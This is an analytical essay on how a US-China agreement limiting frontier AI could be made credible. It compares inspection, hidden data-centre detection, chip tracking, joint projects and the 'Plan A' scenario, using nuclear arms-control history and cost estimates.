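An arrangement between states is credible if each has reason to expect the other to comply. No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so that reason has to come from what each would gain or lose by breaking the promise. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and had enforceable brakes.

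Suppose a state that cheats gains *G* if it gets away with it, and loses *L* if others catch it early enough to stop it. Let *v* be the chance that they do. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *v*)*G* − *vL*,

while complying is worth zero. Compliance therefore pays when

*v* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a state gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 5 when caught, the chance of timely detection must be at least two-thirds to deter it. If the gain rises to 100 and the penalty stays at 5, the chance must be about 95%. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspection. With a gain of 100, the penalty must be at least 33 if the chance of detection is 75%, and at least 100 if the chance is 50%.

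The gain from cheating, *G*, depends on what the agreement forbids. A state that secretly skips a three-month safety test gains three months, but one that secretly builds superintelligence while everyone else has stopped could gain far more, so a halt needs much better inspection than a testing rule. In a stag hunt, *G* is negative as long as the rival is careful, so inspection only has to reassure each side that the other is being careful.

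Detection also has to come in time. Suppose inspectors visit once a month, and each visit has a 20% chance of exposing a secret project. If the project takes six months, they have a 74% chance of finding it before it is finished. That is enough to deter a state from cheating for a prize of 10, but not for a prize of 100. If AI speeds up research so that the project takes only two months, the chance falls to 36%. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the time others need to discover a breakout with the time a state needs to complete one, and asking whether anyone could disrupt the work in between.

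### The 1946 argument against inspection

The idea that joint ownership is easier to trust than inspection dates from early 1946, when the US State Department asked a board of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known scientist. The board's argument in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, also named after the diplomat Dean Acheson, has six steps.

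1. A uranium mine or a reactor can serve a power station or a bomb.
2. If nations own mines and reactors, inspectors have to judge what each one is for.
3. Rival nations will be tempted to cheat, and a ban that rests only on good faith and policing makes the temptation stronger.
4. Inspection therefore can't provide security while nations own the dangerous facilities.
5. If only an international agency may own them, any national mine or reactor is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for.
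6. An agency that builds reactors will also know enough to recognise new dangers, and will attract good scientists, which a mere police force would not.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that an international agency should carry out all the dangerous nuclear work. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a "red light", and other countries would not have to wait for proof that the uranium was going into a bomb. The report also required the plan to give other nations enough warning to act, and to leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

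The fifth step is the most convincing, because inspectors can establish that a mine exists much more easily than they can find out what its owner intends. International ownership raises *v* in the compliance condition.

The third step is weaker, because the United States and the Soviet Union would still have been rivals even after the reactors were transferred to an agency. The transfer might also have made cheating more rewarding. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the first country to get the bomb upsets the balance of power much more than the tenth does. If the plan had worked, no state would have had a bomb, so a state that cheated successfully would have been the only nuclear power.

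Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version would have made punishment certain for violators and stopped the great powers from using their vetoes to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

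Overconfidence made agreement harder, because a leader who expects to keep a monopoly has little reason to share it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that President Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer argued persuasively that they soon would.

The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that two rivals can each want the other to go first. It doesn't show that cheating on the plan would have been easy, because nobody ever tried it. A joint American–Chinese laboratory would also face the problem of who goes first. The United States would hesitate to hand over its best model before China closed its separate laboratories, and China would hesitate to close them before it had the model.

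### What nuclear inspectors found

Governments chose inspection instead. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear sites. More than 20 countries without nuclear weapons now run nuclear power stations, so Lilienthal's board was too pessimistic about inspecting reactors under national control.

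The failures mostly involved places that inspectors didn't know about or couldn't enter. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors learned the scale of its secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa built nuclear weapons while it was outside the treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it did so entirely undetected, but a Soviet satellite had spotted a suspected test site there in 1977.

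North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors noticed inconsistencies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries knew what was happening, but no penalty they were willing to impose outweighed the value North Korea placed on a bomb.

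This record is less informative about rival great powers. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the IAEA works differently for these five states. They also attribute the treaty's success to American and Soviet pressure. The superpowers protected states that complied, which made a bomb less valuable to those states, and threatened states that did not.

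The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, report that new ways of checking missiles helped make the INF Treaty of 1987 possible. Missiles suit inspection because an inspector can count them without learning how to build them, and a side with thousands of warheads gains little by hiding ten. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that showing a cyberweapon to a rival can make it useless, because its value depends on secrecy. Inspecting AI developers could do similar damage, since their most valuable secrets are easy to copy.

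### What inspectors could check in AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions.

1. Did a developer use its chips for the work it declared?
2. Does that work follow the rules?
3. Did the developer run anything else in data centres that inspectors know about?
4. Are there data centres that inspectors don't know about?

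A state that cheats will choose the kind of violation inspectors are worst at finding. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating in known data centres but only 50% in hidden ones, its chance of being caught is 50%.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that states could combine.

| Method | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Current chips are probably not secure against a determined state, and better ones would take years to spread |
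| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | They could fit existing chips, but the analysis needs more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work explains what the chips consumed | They could fit existing chips, but a cheat might disguise one kind of work as another |
| Whistleblowing | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
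| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready now, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages reveal activity | In use now, but hard for third parties to check |

Using several independent methods makes a violation more likely to be detected. If three methods each have a 60% chance of exposing the same violation, there is a 94% chance that at least one will.

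Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a developer's work without requiring it to show its model to foreign officials. In their proposal, a device in the developer's data centre records a short code calculated from the data passing through it. The code doesn't reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code. The developer later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. Computers there check that the data match the code and test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

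Inspectors also have to account for the rest of a data centre's time. Suppose 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can explain 6.9 million of them. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its maximum, the missing 300,000 chip-hours are enough for 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half of the 10²⁴ that the MIRI draft would allow for training a model, but after three months of similar gaps, a secret training run could have exceeded the limit.

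Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort and perhaps sooner. They think devices outside the chips might take only months to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect most technical methods to need years of research, but add that states can often send inspectors to count chips and install cameras instead.

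Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work together on ways to check AI safety commitments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues describe several methods but caution that some are more mature than others. They want both countries to be able to trust the research itself, since neither will rely on a device it suspects the other of having rigged.

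### Foreign inspectors inside laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes using inspectors instead of the new equipment. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could read staff messages, work logs and code and see what the chips were doing, but they couldn't change anything. They could also question employees, walk through data centres and have AI systems search the company's records for violations. Many of these records already exist, according to the article, because companies log their experiments and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes.

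Inspectors with this much access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by measuring power use. To enforce a ban on AI systems designing their own successors, they could pick out the jobs that used the most computing power and ask what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or examine training data to see which abilities a company was trying to improve.

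Harack and colleagues think verification needs years of preparation, while according to the AI Frontiers proposal, governments could start as soon as they wanted to. The estimates differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues want a system that could check even sensitive military uses of AI without exposing them. The AI Frontiers proposal accepts that inspectors will learn trade secrets, on the grounds that both governments can steal them anyway. Employees move between companies, spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into networks.

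Stealing a secret is still slower and less certain than reading it with permission. American companies could try to improve their security, but under this proposal China would see their methods regardless. The United States would have more to lose because its laboratories are ahead, but it would keep its advantage in chips. If that advantage is as large as Parrack estimates, the loss might be tolerable.

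The proposal would make cheating inside a known laboratory much riskier. Its inspectors would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips they had seen, and would also check satellite images and electricity records. If either country refused or withdrew access, the other could restrict chip exports, sabotage suppliers or disrupt training runs with cyberattacks. Such threats raise *L*, but they also give a nervous government another reason to hide its data centres.

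### The search for hidden data centres

A secret data centre needs chips, electricity, cooling and staff, and each can give it away. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how these outward signs change with the data centre's size. The table combines their estimates with the time each data centre would need for two amounts of training, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The lower amount is the MIRI draft's limit, and the higher is the level above which MacAskill's joint project would require permission for outside training.

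| Hidden H100 chips | What it looks like from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | A building with cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment, drawing 10 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
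| 100,000 | A site that draws about 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 10 months |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one. A thousand hidden chips could break the MIRI limit in a month, and a satellite probably wouldn't find them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Even large sites might go unnoticed if a government worked hard to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

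Training a model in secret gets easier as training needs less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁶ in two years. Ten thousand hidden chips could then train it in about 11 months instead of 8 years.

A government could also split the training of a model among several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres, with 5,000 chips each, training one model together. Each centre would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could easily afford this arrangement even if it cost 30% more than a single large site.

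For this reason, they would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This is possible because one Taiwanese company makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the memory they need. If inspectors could follow every new chip, a state could cheat only with chips it had hidden before the agreement started. Koopmanschap and Barten report that outsiders can already trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect further work to leave about a million unexplained, a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster that is still high enough to be a concern.

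People may reveal secret projects that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues note that building a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, any of whom might talk. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 92% for a project with 500 people but only 22% for one with 50. As AI agents take over the work of researchers and engineers, fewer people will be able to report a secret project.

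States could not enforce a rule against certain kinds of research by counting chips, because some of that research needs few of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking compliance with such rules, including ways to find covert projects.

### Would a monopoly need less monitoring?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect an international monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than limits on national programmes. Any frontier training outside the project would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to look inside each country's laboratories to check whether training runs followed the rules.

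This is an advantage for governments that want to protect their secrets, but it doesn't make cheating much easier to detect. The project would remove the need to check declared national laboratories, because there wouldn't be any, but a member could still cheat in a hidden data centre, which inspectors would have to find. If they had a 50% chance of finding one before the merger, they would have about the same chance afterwards.

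Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources already verifiable, meaning that members can check that nobody is misusing what they have pooled. This favours a joint project less than it seems to, because the checks don't cover what members do outside it. For example, a Chinese official working at the joint laboratory would see what happened there but learn nothing about a data centre in Nevada.

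The "red light" is also less clear for chips than for uranium mines. After a merger, countries would still need large data centres to run the project's models for hospitals, companies and armies, and the same chips can often train models. Goldstein and Salib's plan would give the United States and China equal shares of the chips that run finished models. A large Chinese data centre would then be legal, so inspectors would have to look inside it.

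Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code.

States can also have a clear sign of a violation without merging their projects. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, so a larger undeclared cluster breaks the rule whatever its owner uses it for. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation and investigate before perhaps demanding a temporary shutdown, and a cheat could keep working in the meantime. A simple limit on possession shortens that delay and leaves less to argue about.

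A monopoly has another advantage because it can lower *G*. If the joint project is well ahead and shares its models with all its members, a secret national project starts from behind and may never catch up. Scher and Thiergart explain that whoever has the most chips tends to keep the best models, even as training gets cheaper for everyone. But under a long halt, the permitted models stop improving while secret training gets cheaper every year. A monopoly may therefore be easier to trust than a halt, even with the same inspectors.

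That advantage would shrink if the project stopped for a long time to do safety work. It is also smaller when the alternative is a three-month testing rule, because a state would gain little by cheating on that rule. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 5, a 70% chance of detection is enough for the testing rule, so inspectors could handle the problem without a merger.

### What is left if the arrangement collapses

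Each government will also ask where it would stand if the other side left.

| Arrangement | What a state has left after a collapse |
|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Its own rules, and its own testers if it kept them |
| Multinational floor | Its own laboratories and chips, and roughly its old lead or deficit |
| Foreign inspectors in laboratories | The same, except that both sides know each other's methods |
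| Long halt | Its chips and old models, with less distance between rivals |
| Joint laboratory with data centres in both countries | A copy of the model and the chips on its territory |
| Joint project in one country | Almost everything for the host, and returning scientists for the others |

If a shared standard for AI collapsed, both countries could be left about where they started, provided that neither had already used a hidden data centre to pull ahead. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, both it and the United States kept their weapons and lost mainly information about each other's arsenals.

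The collapse of a joint laboratory would change the balance much more. The earlier comparison of a race, a standard and a laboratory used values of 1 for winning, 0.6 for sharing, 0 for losing and −1 for a disaster, with a 15% risk of disaster in a race. Suppose the race resumes if a standard collapses, and the United States again has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose also that if a joint laboratory collapses, the two countries are evenly matched, because each has the model and half the chips.

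| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Standard holds | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Standard collapses | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Joint laboratory holds | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Joint laboratory collapses | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Even if the joint laboratory were certain to last, the United States should prefer it to the shared standard only if it thought the standard had more than a 74% chance of collapsing. Premise 5 is hard to defend to an American government unless inspection is that unreliable. On these figures, China would do better with a joint laboratory that collapsed than with a standard that lasted. American officials could notice this and suspect that China meant to take its copy of the model and leave.

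Members of a joint project have to worry that a country hosting its data centres will seize them. MacAskill's plan would put half the data centres in the United States, and Belfield's would put all of them there. A host that seized them would be breaking the agreement openly, and Lilienthal's board thought there could be no clearer sign of danger than interference with an international plant. The board proposed spreading the agency's plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a monopoly by seizing the ones on its soil.

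That precaution suited nuclear plants because a country that seized one would still have to turn the material into bombs, which gave the others time to respond. A government that seized a data centre running a finished model could use the model the same day. Other countries would know about the seizure, but almost certainly too late to respond. Spreading the data centres among several countries would divide the chips, but any country that could run the model would still have all of it.

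## What each arrangement would cost

According to Premise 5, no less burdensome or more credible arrangement could do what a merger does. Any of these arrangements would require states to spend money, take time to negotiate and build it, give up some control, and forgo some progress in AI. States might also find it hard to leave.

A three-month test delays a model by three months whether two governments enforce it separately or one joint laboratory carries it out. The table therefore omits that delay and shows only what each arrangement adds. It also omits money that governments and companies would have spent anyway.

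| | Mutual recognition | Multinational floor | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Very little, and developers save on repeated tests | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year for inspectors, plus up to 1% of the cost of new data centres | Tens of billions of dollars per data centre, minus what members stop spending on their own |
| Time | Months to a few years, once countries have approvals to recognise | Months to negotiate at best, and probably years to equip the inspectors | About a year among willing allies, decades at worst |
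| Control given up | The final say over some foreign models | The right to set weaker rules and to keep inspectors out | Separate frontier development, and for most members the final say over the shared model |
| Extra progress forgone | None | Little, unless data centres have to stand idle until inspectors have equipment | Unclear, because pooled chips speed research up and bureaucracy slows it down |
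| Leaving | Easy for a state that kept its own testers | Fairly easy, because each state still has its developers | Hard for any state that closed its laboratories |

Mutual recognition is the cheapest arrangement, but unlike a merger, it can't raise a standard or stop one from falling. A shared minimum standard is the serious alternative to a merger.

### Money

The IAEA spends about €160 million of its regular budget each year on its nuclear inspections, which cover more than 180 countries.

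An AI inspectorate would probably cost more than the IAEA. The IAEA does little inspecting in the five recognised nuclear powers, but AI inspectors would do most of their work in two of them, the United States and China. The IAEA's budget also leaves out what governments and power companies spend on their own records and equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, estimated in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that verification hardware for AI would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, then add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

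Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. On Kokotajlo's higher figure, verification hardware for one such data centre would cost at least $500 million. That is more than twice what the IAEA spends on inspections in a year, but a very small fraction of the data centre's cost.

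A joint project would have to pay for the data centre too. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model for shared AI research, has a budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost as much as running CERN for more than 30 years. CERN's largest collider has been running since 2008, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years, so an AI project would have to keep buying new ones.

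CERN is an even worse guide to what members of a joint AI project would give up, because it publishes its results and no country had to close its best companies to join.

Most of the money for a joint AI project might not be extra spending, however. Suppose *n* developers would each have spent *X* on their next training run, and the project replaces all of these runs with a single run that costs *k* times as much as one of them. The extra cost is

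(*k* − *n*)*X*.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought calls for runs 3 or 10 times the usual size. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that price, replacing two runs with one three times as large would add $1 trillion to the total cost, and replacing them with one ten times as large would add $8 trillion. Replacing five runs with one three times as large would save $2 trillion.

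A merger could cost less than having no agreement, provided that members stop their own training and don't spend all the savings on a bigger model. They would save much less on the chips that run finished models, because they would still need those chips to serve customers.

If the danger is as great as supporters believe, even a high cost is a weak argument against merging. Suppose a merger costs $1 trillion more than a floor, and failure under either would do $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world produces in a year. The merger is worth the extra money if it makes failure at least one percentage point less likely. If it cost $8 trillion more, it would have to make failure at least eight points less likely.

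### Time to negotiate and build

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how slowly rivals can build something together. Its seven members include the United States, China and Russia. Mikhail Gorbachev raised the idea with Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the members signed the agreement in 2006. They expected to spend about €5 billion and switch the reactor on in 2016. Under the plan ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034. Common estimates of the total cost now exceed €20 billion.

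An AI data centre is much easier to build than a fusion reactor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months. Companies have built many data centres from standard parts, while ITER is the first reactor of its kind.

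ITER's politics may be more relevant than its engineering. Members contribute mainly parts instead of money because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them, so parts from different countries have to fit together. Members of an AI project would have similar reasons to argue over who got the data centres, the contracts and the best jobs.

Intelsat, MacAskill's model, was much faster. Eleven countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit by the following April. But the Soviet Union was not a member, and the United States held most of the votes. The permanent agreement came into force only in 1973.

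The difference between eight months and 21 years could determine whether a project is useful. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a negotiation as long as ITER's would finish almost two decades too late.

A floor could also take too long to set up. Governments negotiated the 1944 aviation convention in about a month, but Harack and colleagues expect data-centre verification to take a few years of serious effort. An agreement that came before then could be expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because inspectors don't yet have the tools to check what a running one is doing. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his point is consistent with what Harack and colleagues say about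 the technology.

If the $35 billion of Nvidia equipment in a gigawatt data centre lasts five years, each month the site sits idle wastes almost $600 million. Verification hardware that cost $500 million would pay for itself if it let the site reopen one month earlier. A less ambitious minimum standard could avoid this cost, since governments can require a three-month test before release without switching anything off.

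### Control and the cost of leaving

States that adopt shared minimum standards give up some control by letting foreigners inspect their data centres, but each still decides which companies may build AI and what values the models should have. Members of a joint project would settle those questions together. In MacAskill's version, the United States could win ordinary votes alone, so the other members would give up much more control than it would.

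A state that leaves a shared minimum standard can repeal its law, and it still has its developers. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that limits computing power. An outsider would need roughly that long to build a data centre capable of training at the limit, so members would have time to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

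Under the ITER agreement, no member could withdraw in the first ten years, and the host can't withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. A partner leaving a joint AI project might also have to rebuild its own laboratory. Even if it could build a data centre in four months, it would still need chips, researchers and a model to start from.

Making an agreement hard to leave discourages breakout. But Finke expects states to want a plausible way out, since their views on AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views on most subjects. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it.

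### How a limit on AI might end

In a paper written for a workshop in July 2026, Finke considers when states should relax an agreement that caps the computing power used for training. Eight earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, are of little help because they mostly set out what happens when a member wants to leave, and none lists the conditions under which its purpose would be complete.

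Scher and colleagues proposed a halt that could last decades. According to Finke, they would end it only if several conditions held, including a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence are effective, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI development project. A joint project would then be a way to end a halt rather than an alternative to one.

Finke rates this option and several others on four criteria: how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen (accuracy), how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met (verifiability), how much sovereignty states keep, and whether there is a successful precedent.

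| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has ended | Low | High | Medium | High |

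The global project's accuracy is only medium because creating an organisation doesn't make AI safe. It would let the members spend more on safety without fear of a competitor, but they would still have to decide when to continue. Finke also says the project would need a "perhaps unprecedented" level of coordination between states. It could become more powerful than any one member, so few governments would want to create it. If the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limit in force by refusing.

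These are one researcher's judgements, and adding them up would be misleading. An absence of incidents scores at least as well as a global project on every criterion, but Finke warns that it gives little evidence of what would happen once the limit was gone. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately.

Finke's own recommendation, a five-year limit, doesn't require a merger. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

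### Combining the arrangements

States can use more than one arrangement. A country could start with minimum national rules and invite others to match them. It would then have working rules and experienced regulators to show its partners, although it would bear the delay alone until they joined. Lifland and colleagues, who favour this order, would begin with the simplest rules and extend American limits abroad as early as possible.

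A floor could also come before a joint project. Negotiating the project might still take years, but nobody would be racing at full speed in the meantime, so a delay like ITER's would do less damage. States could also see whether inspection worked before they shared their best models. They might then decide they didn't need the project.

If states went straight to a joint project, they would still need shared minimum standards for those that stayed outside it. MacAskill describes the rewards and trade penalties in his plan as a way to get states that don't want to join "to at least abide by minimal safety standards". Finke likewise assumes that everyone outside a global project would remain under the original limit.

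This weakens premise 5. If a joint project also needs minimum safety standards for states outside it, its members have to pay for most of the inspectors who check those standards, as well as for the project itself.

### Plan A as a worked sequence

The most detailed sequence of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

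Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the deal would work.

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find the existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them.
2. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.
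3. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train better models under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to align stronger ones.
5. If that succeeds, they go on to superintelligence around 2040.

This arrangement would set minimum standards shared by several countries and a limit on AI capability that changes over time, without a merger. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the others were doing.

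But the United States would lose its lead under Plan A, as it would in a joint laboratory with China, whereas an ordinary floor would preserve it. Companies would have to publish their AI research so that competitors in other countries could catch up. Astral Codex Ten expects this to attract China, which would get a tie in a race it was losing. An American government that valued its lead would find the plan unattractive.

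The progress lost to the delay is harder to judge. Superintelligence would come ten years later, but the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. In the scenario, even this is slow compared with what uncontrolled AI would do. Someone who doubts these economic forecasts would estimate both the benefits of the delay and the progress lost very differently.

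Plan A can't last forever, because the two countries might have hidden 1.5% of the chips, and a secret project using them could eventually gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade.

Leaving the deal would be expensive by design. The world would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. To prevent this, Kokotajlo wants both sides to be able to destroy the data centres built after the deal. At $50 billion a gigawatt, a country that had added 20 gigawatts would lose $1 trillion.

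The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that governments would accept this threat. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by triggering the destruction. It adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous.

Its main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. A simple improvement would be to prohibit any disputed method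 until both countries approved it, though this would give each country a veto and delay some useful research.

The essay also objects to the loss of privacy. Governments could read much of what people asked AI systems to do, at a time when nearly all business and politics might depend on those systems. Plan A would exempt only a small share of computing power from this record-keeping. The author who replied said the plan would still work if the exempt share were much larger.

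Kokotajlo gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he thinks it has about a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe.

He also has doubts about the order of events in the scenario, where almost nothing important happens before the deal with China apart from modest American laws on matters such as transparency. In August he told Lawfare that this might have been a mistake. He thinks that a good domestic version would make the deal more likely, and that Americans want regulation whatever China is doing, though China hawks will say that the United States can't act until China does.

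Another reason to start with national rules is that they are easier to undo. A government can repeal a testing rule that doesn't work, but it can't take back research secrets or a model it has shared with a rival. The exception is verification hardware, which governments should start developing before they reach any agreement, because it takes years to prepare and both shared minimum standards and a joint project would need it.
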